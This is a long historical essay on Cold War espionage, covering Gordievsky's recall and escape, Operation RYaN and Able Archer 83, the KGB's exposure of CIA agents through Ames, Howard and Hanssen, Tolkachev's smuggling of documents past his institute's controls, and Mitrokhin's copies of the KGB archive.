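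### How MI6 protected him

Gordievsky was doing poorly at his official job, and his superiors in Moscow were losing patience, so MI6 gave him information for his reports that was "genuine, though valueless", in Macintyre's phrase. The British government also expelled his boss, Igor Titov, in March 1983, and Gordievsky took Titov's place. It soon expelled two more of his superiors. On 28 April 1985 the KGB made him its resident, or head of station, in London.

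Very few people knew about Gordievsky. Macintyre writes that only three ministers, including Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, knew there was an agent in the Soviet embassy, and none of them knew his name. MI6 passed some of his information to the CIA in small amounts without saying where it came from. This annoyed Burton Gerber, who ran the CIA's Soviet operations, and he had the British source investigated by Aldrich Ames, an officer who soon afterwards volunteered to spy for the KGB. MI6 had kept Gordievsky's name from the CIA for more than a decade, but by March 1985 Ames had worked it out from the reports the CIA was receiving.

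### Operation RYaN

RYaN is a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB started the operation in 1981, under its chairman Yuri Andropov, to detect preparations for an American surprise attack. In February 1983 headquarters sent some of its stations abroad instructions and a list of signs to look for. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020), a study based on Warsaw Pact archives, describes the signs that the planners considered, including unusually full parking lots at government buildings, big blood drives, museums closing to evacuate their collections, large transfers of money to Swiss banks and the mass slaughter of livestock.

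Gordievsky could tell MI6 how KGB officers in London treated these orders. He said that they did not believe in the danger and ignored the requests until they saw that Moscow was serious. In the summer of 1983 they sent some reports that he later thought might have fed the alarm. KGB stations had to report worrying information even if they doubted it, so headquarters could mistake reports prompted by its own fears for independent evidence. An outsider who saw Soviet diplomats counting lighted windows could not have known that they thought the exercise pointless.

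MI6 learned of RYaN within about two years of its start, and probably soon after the instructions reached London. The KGB's technology theft, by comparison, stayed secret for eleven years. MI6 was also lucky that the KGB sent the order to a station where MI6 had an agent.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Miles dates it to 7–11 November. In many accounts it begins on 2 November, but Nate Jones of the National Security Archive disputes this in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017), citing a US Air Force report written at the time.

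Gordievsky recalled that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases. He concluded that KGB headquarters feared the countdown to a real attack might have begun.

Parts of the Soviet air force certainly reacted. The best account comes from Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe. The State Department printed his 1989 memorandum in an official history. On the evening of 2 November, fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert, with orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it ready to take off at 30 minutes' notice. If the order applied to the whole force, it covered at least 108 aircraft. A month later Perroots read an intercept report that the Soviet air army in Poland had made preparations "for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

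Perroots saw the first report on 5 November and advised his commander not to raise the American alert level. He wrote that he wasn't sure what he would have advised had he known everything he learned afterwards. Gordievsky supplied none of that information in time. He had seen the KGB's worried telegrams but, as Perroots stressed, knew nothing of the Soviet military alert or the armed aircraft. American intercepts and photographs showed the aircraft but not the reason for them.

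American intelligence agencies concluded in May and August 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war and that their talk of war was propaganda. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews the agencies' work, found that the agencies had been far too confident in this conclusion. The board thought the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" without meaning to. The National Security Archive (2015), which got the board's report declassified after 12 years, says the report shows the war scare was real.

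Miles argues that it was not, at least not in November 1983. He points out that the story of a near miss goes back almost entirely to Gordievsky, whose telegram has never turned up in the archives. His other evidence is mostly from the Soviet side:

- East German and Czechoslovak intelligence officers described Able Archer as a routine exercise, and the Stasi's spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war.
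- The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, next met on 15 November and discussed only domestic matters. It had held an emergency meeting in September after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner.
- The air force ended its alert on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to nuclear strikes. Commanders who expected a real attack under cover of the exercise would have done the opposite.
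- Only a month earlier, the head of KGB foreign intelligence had told the Stasi that the central decisions on RYaN were still to be taken.

The last point is weaker than the others. Miles shows that the computer system meant to analyse RYaN's data was a research project for years, but the order to look for signs of an attack was real, and KGB officers in London acted on it. The timing of the alert and the Politburo's agenda are harder to dismiss. Some Soviet generals who later denied any scare had reason to deny it, though the East German reports were written at the time.

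The National Security Archive returned to the subject in November 2025, after the State Department had deleted the Perroots memorandum and related papers from its history without notice. It cites a February 1984 article in *Military Thought* that described NATO's latest exercises as hard to tell apart from preparations for a real attack. The Archive also published a March 1984 British summary, which noted that NATO had changed its message formats and added practice alerts before the exercise. These papers make Soviet concern about exercises quite believable, but they don't show that anyone in Moscow considered striking first that week.

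Gordievsky was a very good source on what KGB headquarters asked its officers to do, but a much weaker one on what the Politburo or the General Staff believed. He seems to have been aware of this limit, since he said in his 1985 debriefing that the RYaN panic might have been a maneuver in internal Soviet politics. Miles, following the historian Mark Kramer, thinks Gordievsky probably misread a telegram that passed on unfounded rumors.

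### What his reports changed

London took the warnings more seriously than Washington did. In the spring of 1984, British officials drafted a paper on Soviet fears of a surprise NATO attack and raised the subject with the Americans. A CIA memorandum from March suggests that some American officials also wanted to warn Moscow before future nuclear exercises. But the advisory board found that American analysts had responded poorly to a report on Soviet fears from this period.

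Accounts conflict on how Gordievsky's reports affected President Reagan. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said in 1988 that he had discussed the reports with the president several times. He recalled that Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending to be afraid, and meant to ignore it either way. McFarlane said Reagan had long planned the more conciliatory policy he announced in January 1984. The National Security Archive objects that Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 November 1983 that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them.

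The diary is better evidence of Reagan's mood than a recollection five years later. But in that entry he mentions neither a British source nor the exercise, and he had heard about Soviet anxiety through many channels. Gordievsky's reports may have helped persuade him that the fear was genuine. The Associated Press obituary that The Independent carried in March 2025 credits Gordievsky's intelligence with helping to avoid a dangerous escalation. That can't be true of Able Archer, since Perroots made the decision that mattered without that intelligence.

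Gordievsky's influence in Washington was easier to see after his escape. In October 1985 American agencies circulated his full account of RYaN, with KGB documents, to a restricted group of readers. CIA director William Casey visited him to ask what Reagan should say at his first summit with the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

### Recall and interrogation

In May 1985, within weeks of Gordievsky's promotion, KGB headquarters summoned him to Moscow. MI6 told him he could defect instead, but he decided to go and arrived on 19 May. According to The Daily Beast's *How the KGB Closed In On Its Most Notorious Double Agent*, he reasoned at the airport that the KGB would have arrested him on the spot if it had known the truth.

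His superiors then gave him drugged brandy and questioned him, for five hours according to Spyscape's *Escape or Die*. By his own account he admitted nothing. The KGB brought his wife Leila and their two small daughters back from London, kept him under heavy surveillance and sent him to rest at a sanatorium for senior officials.

The KGB's reasons for leaving him free can only be inferred. In May, its investigators knew or believed that there was a British agent, probably in the London station, but Gordievsky was not their only suspect. They may have hoped for a confession, which they did not get by giving him the brandy. Their uncertainty does not explain why he remained free after 13 June, when Ames gave the KGB a list of 25 Western agents that included Gordievsky. After that, the KGB may have been waiting to catch him with a British contact, as it had apparently done with Penkovsky, or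 it may have wanted to avoid drawing attention to Ames. It must also have assumed that he had no way out of the country.

### The escape

Under PIMLICO, Gordievsky had to appear at an agreed place in Moscow, where an MI6 officer would acknowledge him by walking past eating a chocolate bar. He also tried to hand over a written message. We Are The Mighty's *This Soviet colonel managed a crazy escape from the KGB* describes him walking for three hours to lose his watchers, then finding Red Square closed for renovation. A later attempt succeeded. Meanwhile, he accepted invitations for dates when he meant to be gone. He had sounded out Leila about leaving, and when she dismissed the idea, he decided to go without her or the children.

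On the afternoon of Friday 19 July, Gordievsky slipped out of his apartment block, keeping close to the bushes to avoid a surveillance car. He took a train to Leningrad, a suburban train to Zelenogorsk and then a bus towards Vyborg, near the Finnish border. MI6 officers from the embassy picked him up by the road and put him in the trunk of a car, under a blanket meant to hide his body heat from the border guards. The officers were traveling as diplomats, whose cars the guards were not supposed to search. Foy dates the crossing to Sunday 21 July, though other accounts put it a day earlier. Once across, the officers played Sibelius's *Finlandia* to let him know they were in Finland.

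Surveillance should have stopped him. The KGB had a single known suspect, in its own capital, and lost him for long enough that he could cross several hundred miles of Soviet territory by public transport. Foy writes that even when its officers began to look for him, they showed little urgency. The border failed for much the same reason as it had with Stiller. According to Wikipedia's *Oleg Gordievsky*, embarrassment over the escape disrupted careers in the Leningrad KGB, which was responsible for watching British subjects.

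A military tribunal sentenced Gordievsky to death in his absence in November 1985, but the KGB could still punish his family. His wife, Leila, lost her job and apartment and lived under virtual house arrest. The Soviet authorities let her and the couple's daughters leave only in September 1991, after the failed coup against Gorbachev had brought in a new KGB chairman.

### Who gave him away

Most people involved in the case believe that Ames prompted the recall. He had volunteered to the KGB in mid-April, and Foy thinks he probably mentioned a British agent at his first meeting. But it is unclear whether he gave a name before 13 June, almost a month after Gordievsky had landed in Moscow. A partial description might have been enough for the KGB to narrow down the suspects in a small station. Otherwise, the KGB must have come to suspect him through another source or its own investigation. Smithsonian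 Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, We Still Don’t Truly Know Who Betrayed These Spies* treats the question as open for Gordievsky and other agents the West lost that year.

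## How the KGB caught Western agents

Gordievsky's recall in May 1985 came near the start of a run of losses for Western intelligence. More than 20 CIA and FBI operations against the Soviet Union failed in 1985 and 1986, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994). In the better-known cases, Soviet spies inside Western services exposed more agents than Soviet domestic surveillance did, but nearly all of those losses date from these two years.

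| Agent | Years active | How the KGB found him | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyotr Popov, GRU | early 1950s to 1959 | It saw a CIA officer post him a letter | Fair; it may have suspected him already |
| Oleg Penkovsky, GRU | 1961–62 | Surveillance of his British contact | Fair; some suspect a tip from the West |
| Aleksandr Ogorodnik, foreign ministry | mid-1970s to 1977 | Unclear; perhaps a Czech spy at the CIA | Weak |
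| Anatoly Filatov, GRU | mid-1970s to 1977 | Unclear | Weak |
| Dmitri Polyakov, GRU | from the early 1960s | Robert Hanssen and Aldrich Ames both named him | Strong |
| Vladimir Vetrov, KGB | 1981–82 | After his arrest for murder | Strong that surveillance missed him, weak on the rest |
| Oleg Gordievsky, KGB | 1974–85 | Probably through Ames | Contested |
| Sergei Bokhan, GRU | about 1975 to 1985 | Unclear | Weak |
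| Adolf Tolkachev, radar engineer | 1979–85 | Edward Lee Howard described him | Strong |
| Three CIA agents arrested in autumn 1985 | until 1985 | Ames named them | Strong |

### Arrests in Moscow

Popov was the CIA's first important agent in Soviet military intelligence. After he returned from Germany in 1958, a CIA officer in Moscow prepared a letter in invisible ink, to post to Popov's home only if a planned meeting failed. According to a CIA paper on the case, the officers misunderstood a signal and posted the letter by mistake. KGB watchers saw this and took the letter from the mailbox. The paper relies here on Yuri Nosenko, the KGB officer whose honesty Bagley doubted. Gateway to Russia's *How a Soviet military intelligence officer became the first CIA double agent* also attributes Popov's exposure to a letter, and reports that the KGB detained him on 18 February 1959 at a railway station,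 with a ticket for Helsinki, and then used him to trap his American contact.

The letter may only have confirmed what the KGB already suspected. George Blake, the Soviet spy in MI6, had learned that the CIA had a senior source in Soviet military intelligence in East Germany, and Bagley believed that an American in Washington had betrayed Popov. But the CIA took a large risk by writing to Popov. The Wilson Center's *A New Twist in the Old Case* presents a KGB file from Lithuania suggesting that the agency would have done better to stay away from him once he was back in Moscow.

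The KGB arrested two more CIA agents in Moscow in 1977. During interrogation, Ogorodnik killed himself with a cyanide pill from the CIA, and a court sentenced Filatov to death, as Macmillan's *Our Spies Are Dying* describes. Some writers say Karl Koecher, a Czech spy who translated for the CIA, exposed Ogorodnik. What first drew attention to Filatov is less clear.

These arrests also made the CIA wary of new volunteers. In January 1978 its headquarters again refused to let its Moscow officers answer Tolkachev, citing two failed cases that were probably these.

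### Tolkachev's seven approaches

Adolf Tolkachev was a leading systems designer at a Moscow radar institute and had a top-secret clearance. Royden (2003), a former senior CIA counterintelligence officer, uses the agency's operational files to tell his story in *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky*.

In January 1977 Tolkachev walked up to a car with American plates at a gas station and left a note on the seat. The driver happened to be the CIA's chief in Moscow. Headquarters told him not to reply, because the KGB often sent false volunteers to identify CIA officers and the note contained no hint of who the writer was or what he knew. Tolkachev approached the chief three more times by May. In December he sent two typed pages about a Soviet aircraft's electronics, but headquarters refused again in early January 1978. In February the Pentagon happened to tell the CIA that it badly wanted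 information on this subject.

Tolkachev understood that the CIA was afraid to meet a stranger, but he was afraid to identify himself on paper. On 16 February he gave the new chief all but two digits of his telephone number, then stood at a bus stop holding two pieces of plywood showing the missing digits. On 1 March, at his seventh approach, he handed over his name, his address and 11 pages of notes.

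Tolkachev then posted three letters, with secret writing on the back, to addresses the CIA controlled. All three arrived with signs that somebody had opened them, but Soviet mail inspectors had not noticed the writing. A CIA officer finally met him on New Year's Day 1979, nearly two years after his first note, and collected 91 pages on his institute's work.

CIA officers met Tolkachev more than 20 times over the following years, on the street or in his parked car. The KGB had too few people to follow every foreigner all the time. The officers left the embassy in disguise or, if a surveillance car was behind them, jumped out of their own car after a turn while the driver raised a pop-up dummy in the empty seat.

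### The institute's document controls

Tolkachev's institute let employees borrow any number of secret documents from its library if they returned them the same day. He took them home under his coat at lunchtime, when his wife and son were out, and photographed them with an ordinary 35-mm camera clamped to the back of a chair. The CIA's miniature cameras were easier to hide at work, but they needed more light and often produced blurred pictures.

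| Period | Controls at the institute | What Tolkachev delivered |
|---|---|---|
| until December 1979 | Documents due back the same day | more than 150 rolls of 35-mm film at two meetings in late 1979 |
| December 1979 to February 1980 | Borrowers had to leave their building pass at the library | film from four miniature cameras |
| February 1980 to about November 1981 | Pass rule dropped | almost 200 rolls at one meeting in June 1980 |
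| from about November 1981 | Pass rule restored | several rolls in December, over a dozen in February 1982 |
| from late 1982 | New passes, handed in at the door on leaving | over a dozen rolls in March 1983 and again in April |
| after the leak inquiry of April 1983 | Controls unchanged, as far as is known | no film in November 1983, 96 frames in April 1984, 90 in October, unreadable film in January 1985 |

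The pass rule stopped staff from taking borrowed documents home, because the library held their building passes and they could not leave without them. While the rule was in force, Tolkachev had to photograph papers in the men's toilet. The institute dropped it after two months because the library closed for lunch, so the women who made up most of the staff could not get their passes back to go shopping.

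When the institute again required staff to leave their passes at the library while they had documents out, Tolkachev sometimes recovered his by saying that his boss was still reading the documents. He had also asked the CIA for a forged pass to leave instead of the real one. Its technicians twice got the color of the cover wrong, and he eventually tore a piece off his real pass for them to match. He first used the forgery successfully in 1982, shortly before the institute changed its passes, which made the forgery useless.

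Tolkachev also worried about the library's records. He needed written permission to see papers from other institutes, and he had to sign for every document, so his card listed far more than his own work required. He told the CIA that if the KGB ever suspected a leak, the cards would quickly lead to him. In March 1981 he replaced his card with a clean one that the CIA had forged.

The danger he had described came in April 1983, when security officers urgently asked for the names of everyone who knew about a new target-recognition system for a Soviet fighter. He had given the CIA information on that system a month earlier. He burned his spying equipment at a country house, and for several days he put a poison pill under his tongue whenever his boss called him in. He was not arrested, and nobody has established what prompted the inquiry. The CIA had not yet circulated his report outside the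 agency, and neither Howard nor Ames is known to have contacted the KGB by then, so Soviet security officers may have come close to him without outside help.

The controls never caught Tolkachev, but they greatly reduced what he could take. He took less material after 1983 partly because the CIA itself told him to stop bringing documents home and refused to replace the camera he had destroyed.

### What the material was worth

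In May 1979, military officers at a CIA seminar said that Tolkachev's first delivery had saved them "up to five years of R&D time". That December, the Defense Department wrote in a memorandum that the US Air Force had completely reversed its plans for a multimillion-dollar electronics package on one of its newest fighters because of his information. By September 1980, the department credited him with shaping billions of dollars' worth of American research and development.

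These judgments come from people who wanted the operation to continue, and no war ever tested them. But the air force's change of plan is better evidence than the praise, because the air force had a lot to lose by acting on bad information. The material also stayed useful for years. Royden cites a CIA estimate that, even if the Soviets discovered the leak, they would need eight to ten years to design and deploy replacements. American analysts kept using the documents until about 1990. According to a 2015 Washington Times review of David Hoffman's book on the case, the documents also showed how far Soviet weapons development lagged behind American work.

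### Edward Lee Howard

On 13 June 1985 a CIA officer went to meet Tolkachev in Moscow, and more than a dozen KGB men jumped out of the bushes and seized the officer. The KGB had arrested Tolkachev sometime in the previous months, and the Soviet authorities executed him in 1986.

The CIA had briefed Edward Lee Howard on Tolkachev in early 1983 to prepare him for his first posting to Moscow. Howard then made damaging admissions in a polygraph (lie detector) test, and the agency dismissed him. He took the dismissal badly and later approached the KGB. Royden dates his likely meetings with its officers to September 1984 and April 1985, while the Senate report gives January and May 1985. Any of these dates except May 1985 would have left the KGB time to identify Tolkachev before the trap.

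Ames named Tolkachev too, but he says he did not give the KGB his full list until 13 June, the day of the ambush. Unless he is lying, Howard is the only known source who could have led the KGB to Tolkachev in time.

In August 1985, the KGB defector Vitaly Yurchenko gave the CIA information that identified Howard. The following month Howard evaded FBI surveillance and fled, eventually settling in the Soviet Union. The Cipher Brief notes that he used a dummy to escape, the same trick CIA officers had used to reach Tolkachev.

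### Blake, Ames and Hanssen

George Blake worked for MI6 and spied for the KGB during the 1950s. Ami Magazine notes that the date of his recruitment is uncertain, though he said he had volunteered while a prisoner in the Korean War. He gave the KGB the names of Western agents and warned it about a tunnel in Berlin from which the CIA and MI6 tapped Soviet military telephone lines. Information from a Polish defector led to Blake's arrest in 1961. Blake told the BBC in 1990 that he had betrayed more than 500 agents but denied that 42 of them had died as a result, and neither number is reliable enough to use in a count.

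Aldrich Ames did more concentrated damage. From 1983 he headed the branch of the CIA's Soviet division that checked whether its agents were genuine and safe, so he could look up nearly all of them. He was also in debt. On 16 April 1985 he left an envelope for the KGB at the Soviet embassy in Washington. In it he asked for $50,000 and described two or three people who had offered to spy for the CIA, but whom the CIA already believed the KGB controlled. By his own account, he meant to do this only once.

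On 13 June Ames gave a Soviet diplomat between five and seven pounds of documents that he had carried out of CIA headquarters in plastic bags. The documents identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources, and other counts go as high as 25. He said later that he wanted to eliminate the people best placed to tell the CIA about him. He eventually admitted giving away information on over a hundred Soviet and East European cases, and received roughly $2.5 million. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the CIA lost virtually all its agents working against the Soviet Union, and that ten of them were executed.

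Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, spied for the GRU from 1979 to 1981, then for the KGB and its Russian successor from 1985 to 1991 and from 1999 to 2001. He handed over thousands of pages of secret documents, including American plans for nuclear war. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), he also betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed. Adding these deaths to the ten in the Ames case could count some people twice, because Hanssen and Ames named some of the same sources.

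Polyakov was one of them. Blakemore describes how he rose steadily in the GRU while passing the Americans information on subjects such as the growing hostility between Moscow and Beijing. The Soviets did not always arrest an agent soon after a spy abroad named him. Hanssen is generally thought to have told the GRU about Polyakov by 1980, but Polyakov was arrested only in 1986, after Ames had also named him.

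Some losses remain unexplained even though all four men are known. In May 1985, several weeks before Ames handed over his list, the CIA noticed that Moscow had suddenly recalled one of the agency's sources, probably Sergei Bokhan, a GRU officer in Athens. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Bokhan's chief showed him a cable that said his son was having trouble at military school and suggested he go home early. Bokhan had just heard from a relative that his son was doing well, so he knew the cable was a trick and fled. Howard may have exposed him, or Ames may have said more in April and May than he admitted.

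### Why the CIA took until 1994

The KGB made arrests so quickly that it put Ames in danger. His handlers told him they regretted this, but that their political leaders had left them little choice. In January 1987 a CIA counterintelligence officer wrote that he knew of no remaining Soviet case at the agency that was producing anything worthwhile. The CIA and the FBI took another seven years to arrest Ames.

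CIA officials at first had other plausible explanations for the losses. They examined the possibility that the KGB was reading their communications, and one senior official argued that each failed case had its own problems. Howard also accounted for some of the losses. In 1988, investigators counted 16 lost agents. Howard had certainly known about three, might have known about seven more, and could not have known about the other six. The investigators had also spent months in 1987 looking into whether a Marine guard had let the KGB into the Moscow embassy, but it turned out that he had not.

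The KGB encouraged these mistakes. It spread word among its staff that Howard was mainly to blame, and it made arrested agents contact people in the West as if they were still free. In June 1988 one of its officers told the CIA that five of the cases Ames had betrayed had failed because the agents or their American handlers were careless. CIA analysts spent much of the next two years checking his story.

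The CIA was also reluctant to suspect a colleague and assigned few people to the search. In November 1989 a CIA employee reported that Ames, who had gone to Rome with little money, was now living far beyond his salary. The only investigator on the case soon found that Ames had bought a $540,000 house with no sign of a mortgage, and the Treasury reported three large cash transactions. In January 1990 the investigator left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. When he came back, his superiors put him on other leads.

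Ames took a polygraph test in April 1991. The examiner did not have a new background check in which colleagues had described Ames's spending and drinking, and asked no specific questions about his money. Ames showed signs of deception about foreign contacts but passed when he returned four days later. A CIA officer in Bogotá then reported, with very little evidence, that the family of Ames's Colombian wife was well off, and the investigators put the inquiry on hold.

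CIA and FBI investigators had formed a joint team that summer. They listed 198 employees with access to the lost cases and chose 29, including Ames, for closer attention. In 1992 they obtained his bank records and found that many of his deposits followed his lunches with the Soviet diplomat. The FBI opened a full investigation the next year and arrested him on 21 February 1994.

The FBI then looked for another spy, who it believed worked at the CIA. The Justice Department's Inspector General found that the FBI had been pursuing the wrong man at the wrong agency from the start. The spy was Hanssen, who never took a polygraph in his 25 years at the FBI and regularly searched the bureau's computer system for his own name. The FBI caught him only after it received information identifying him in late 2000, reportedly from a Russian source.

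### Soviet security and Western carelessness

Of the twelve agents in the table of arrests and recalls, Soviet spies abroad probably exposed six, and surveillance in Moscow probably exposed two. Vetrov gave himself away by killing a man, and the other three cases are unclear. This is a small sample of famous cases, and it leaves out agents the KGB never found. Even so, Tolkachev, Gordievsky and Bokhan had each spied for six to eleven years before their arrest or recall, despite clearances, informers and opened mail.

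The KGB deserves credit for exploiting Ames and Howard, though both volunteered. Democracies can also recruit spies abroad, and the Americans and British found Blake, Howard and probably Hanssen through leaks from the other side. Physical security at the CIA was not obviously better than at Tolkachev's institute. In the late 1970s the agency began randomly searching people as they left its buildings, but it soon stopped because the searches were inconvenient. The institute had dropped its pass rule for much the same reason.

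A closed state's secrecy depends partly on how well its adversary protects the names of its own sources. If the CIA had guarded its files better, several of the agents who died after 1985 might have kept reporting for years, even with no change in Soviet controls. When the CIA lost its agents in China decades later, the question again arose of how much the losses were due to the state's controls and how much to the CIA's failure to protect its sources.

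## Vasili Mitrokhin's copies of the KGB archive

Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, copied the agency's foreign intelligence files by hand from 1972 to 1984 and was never caught. He hid the notes at his country house and gave them to MI6 in 1992, a few months after the Soviet Union dissolved. Soviet controls failed to stop the copying, but the notes reached the West eight to twenty years after he made them.

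### The move to Yasenevo

Mitrokhin joined Soviet foreign intelligence in 1948. Spartacus Educational's *Vasili Mitrokhin*, an online biography, reports that he mishandled an assignment in 1956. His superiors moved him to the archives of the First Chief Directorate, the KGB's foreign intelligence arm, and told him he would never work in the field again. He spent the following years answering queries from other departments, and what he read there helped turn him against the KGB.

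In June 1972 the directorate began moving from the Lubyanka, the KGB's headquarters in central Moscow, to a new building at Yasenevo on the edge of the city. Mitrokhin spent ten years checking about 300,000 files and sealing them in containers. According to the Wilson Center's *Mitrokhin, Vasili 1922- 2004*, the most sensitive part of the job was checking the files on illegals, spies with false identities.

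Compartmentation limited what most officers could read, but the KGB needed someone to check that every file was complete and arrived safely. It gave this job to Mitrokhin, whom it had judged unfit for spying. The work required him to open every file, so a record of what he had read would not have looked suspicious, whereas Tolkachev had worried that his library card would give him away.

### Past the guards

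Mitrokhin worked alone in a private office. He wrote in tiny handwriting on scraps of paper, crumpled them and threw them into his wastepaper basket, then took them out before going home. At first he hid the scraps in his shoes, but after a few months he put them in his jacket pockets, according to the University of Cambridge (2014).

The guards sometimes looked into bags and briefcases but did not search people. In a review of Gordon Corera's book *The Spy in the Archive*, the CIA officer Ericson (2025) repeats other stories of poor security at the Lubyanka. A woman once wandered the corridors looking for toys, which the department store next door sold. Another time, officers found a drunken vagrant asleep on a window sill and never worked out how he had got in.

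During the week Mitrokhin kept the notes under his mattress. At weekends he took them to his dacha, or country house, and buried them beneath the house. He did not tell even his wife or son.

Document registers could not reveal Mitrokhin's copying because no document was ever missing. The Stasi's rule that two officers share an office might have hampered him. Body searches at the exit would probably have stopped him, but the KGB would have had to search its own officers every evening.

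After retiring in 1984, Mitrokhin typed up much of the material in ten volumes. Eight covered KGB operations in particular regions, and two contained case histories. The Cold War International History Project's *The Mitrokin Archive* (2004), a guide to the papers, explains that he destroyed the handwritten notes for each volume when he finished it, mainly for security.

### Two embassies in the Baltics

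In March 1992 Mitrokhin took a night train from Moscow to the newly independent Baltic states with samples of his archive in a case full of clothes. He went first to the American embassy, where CIA officers were dealing with hundreds of Russians who wanted to leave. They turned him away because they thought he was only a librarian and his papers were probably fakes. Their suspicion of the papers was understandable, since they had no originals to examine, but they were wrong to dismiss him as a librarian, because he had seen far more than most spies could.

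The fullest account of what followed is *The Mitrokhin Inquiry Report* (2000) by the Intelligence and Security Committee, the British parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence services. On 24 March Mitrokhin walked into a British embassy, where the staff took him seriously and asked him to return. On 9 April he gave an MI6 team more than 2,000 closely typed pages. He brought more in June and agreed in September to visit Britain secretly. In October the foreign secretary approved his exfiltration, and Mitrokhin, his family and the rest of the papers reached Britain in November.

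The committee says only that the embassy was in a Baltic capital. Spartacus Educational places both embassies in Riga. But Judd's (2025) article in The Spectator includes a photograph from the first MI6 meeting, captioned as Vilnius, and Ericson mentions Lithuanian help with the escape, so the British meetings seem more likely to have been in Vilnius.

Ericson calls the CIA's refusal "almost inexplicable" because the agency was then looking for a KGB spy in its ranks, who turned out to be Aldrich Ames. Mitrokhin's notes could not have named Ames, since they stop in 1984 and Ames volunteered to the KGB in April 1985. Rejecting Mitrokhin was still a serious mistake, though it did little harm because MI6 shared the material.

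### What the notes gave away

The notes cover KGB activity from 1917 to 1984. The volume on the United States was 800 pages long and listed hundreds of agents and contacts by code name, usually with enough detail to identify them. Besides the typed volumes, Mitrokhin brought 27 envelopes and 107 exercise books of handwritten notes. One envelope held details of 645 KGB agents and contacts. MI6 and its partners used this material to produce more than 3,500 counterintelligence reports for 36 countries. According to Judd, these reports identified 1,000 KGB agents.

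Totals like these are easy to misread. In 1993 the journalist Ronald Kessler reported that many hundreds of Americans, and possibly more than a thousand, had spied for the KGB in recent years. His figure evidently came from Mitrokhin's material, but it included spies from as far back as the 1920s. In Britain, Mitrokhin's notes produced over 200 leads. Many pointed to people who had died or whom MI5 already knew about, and MI5 put most of the new cases in its two lowest categories of importance.

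The notes led to few known prosecutions. Ericson credits them with starting or reviving FBI investigations of Robert Lipka, who had worked at the NSA, George Trofimoff, a colonel in the US Army Reserve, and Jack Barsky, a KGB illegal. American authorities arrested and prosecuted Lipka. The Intelligence and Security Committee also says some of the notes were relevant to the activities of Michael John Smith, whom a British court convicted in 1993. But Smith's offences dated from 1990 to 1992, so the notes can only have provided background.

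An intelligence service can act on a lead without taking anyone to court, for instance by ending a suspect's access to secrets. The notes were still useful for this after eight years, and MI6 expected them to neutralize many of Russia's current agents.

### Melita Norwood and the British inquiry

The best-known name in the archive is Melita Norwood, a secretary at the British Non-Ferrous Metals Research Association, which did secret work for the atomic program in the 1940s. MI5 had concluded by 1966 that she had been a Soviet spy but lacked evidence it could use in court. Mitrokhin's notes confirmed its conclusion in 1992, when she was about 80.

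MI5 could have obtained usable evidence against Melita Norwood only by interviewing her, but it put this off to protect Mitrokhin and the leads to more recent spies. In 1993 its legal adviser warned that prosecuting her might look like harassing an old lady. The officers on the case dropped the idea without consulting the government's law officers, who were responsible for deciding whether to prosecute. The case then "slipped out of sight" until 1998. When MI5 asked the attorney general in March 1999, he replied that 1992 had been the last opportunity. The Times published her name that September.

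The Intelligence and Security Committee praised MI6 for getting Mitrokhin out and for sharing his material with allies. But it called MI5's handling of Norwood a serious failure and found that officials had kept ministers poorly informed. Prime Minister John Major first heard of Mitrokhin in January 1993, nine months after the first contact. In 1999 officials wrongly told Foreign Secretary Robin Cook that the home secretary was clearing the British chapters of a book based on the notes, and Cook approved publication. Some of the confusion came from the strict secrecy around Mitrokhin, but MI5 also blamed the pressure of other work.

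Accounts differ on how much harm Norwood did. The historian Christopher Andrew called her the most important British woman ever to spy for the KGB. The writer David Burke claimed that her information let the Soviet Union test a bomb four years earlier than Western intelligence had thought possible. MI5 told the committee that her value to the bomb's designers was "at most, marginal", and estimated that she saved the Soviet program a few weeks at most. Her employer studied the metal casing around the fuel in British reactors, but the first Soviet reactor copied an American design that the British had not been allowed to see.

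MI5 had a motive to play down a spy it had failed to stop, but its technical argument is persuasive. Burke's four years also roughly match the CIA's forecasting error, which came mostly from trusting the uranium figures. Norwood stayed in touch with the KGB for almost four decades, but she had no authorized access to government secrets after 1949. The University of Cambridge nevertheless describes her as passing on classified information for four decades.

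### Can the notes be trusted?

Mitrokhin brought out no KGB documents. Historians have to work from his copies, and some of these are copies of copies.

| Material | When he made it | Can historians check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten notes for the ten Moscow volumes | 1972–84 | No, he destroyed them |
| The ten Moscow volumes | after he retired in 1984 | Largely open since 2014 |
| Remaining handwritten notes | 1972–84 | No, still closed and classified |
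| 26 volumes typed in London | after 1992 | Partly open, some with deletions |

Mitrokhin chose what to copy, and he saw only part of the KGB's paperwork. He admitted that he had written in a hurry and that his comments sometimes took on "an emotional tone". Some of his material came from the KGB's in-house journal, which printed cleaned-up success stories for staff.

The British government also controlled what readers saw. Mitrokhin had made publication a condition of his cooperation. MI6 chose Andrew to edit the material, partly to keep control of the papers. The text also needed official clearance. Malcolm Rifkind, the foreign secretary in 1996, ruled that the book could not name people the KGB had merely targeted or tried to influence unless a court had convicted them or they agreed. The rule protected people from unproven accusations but left outsiders with less to check. Mitrokhin had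 wanted everything published and told the committee he was unhappy with the result.

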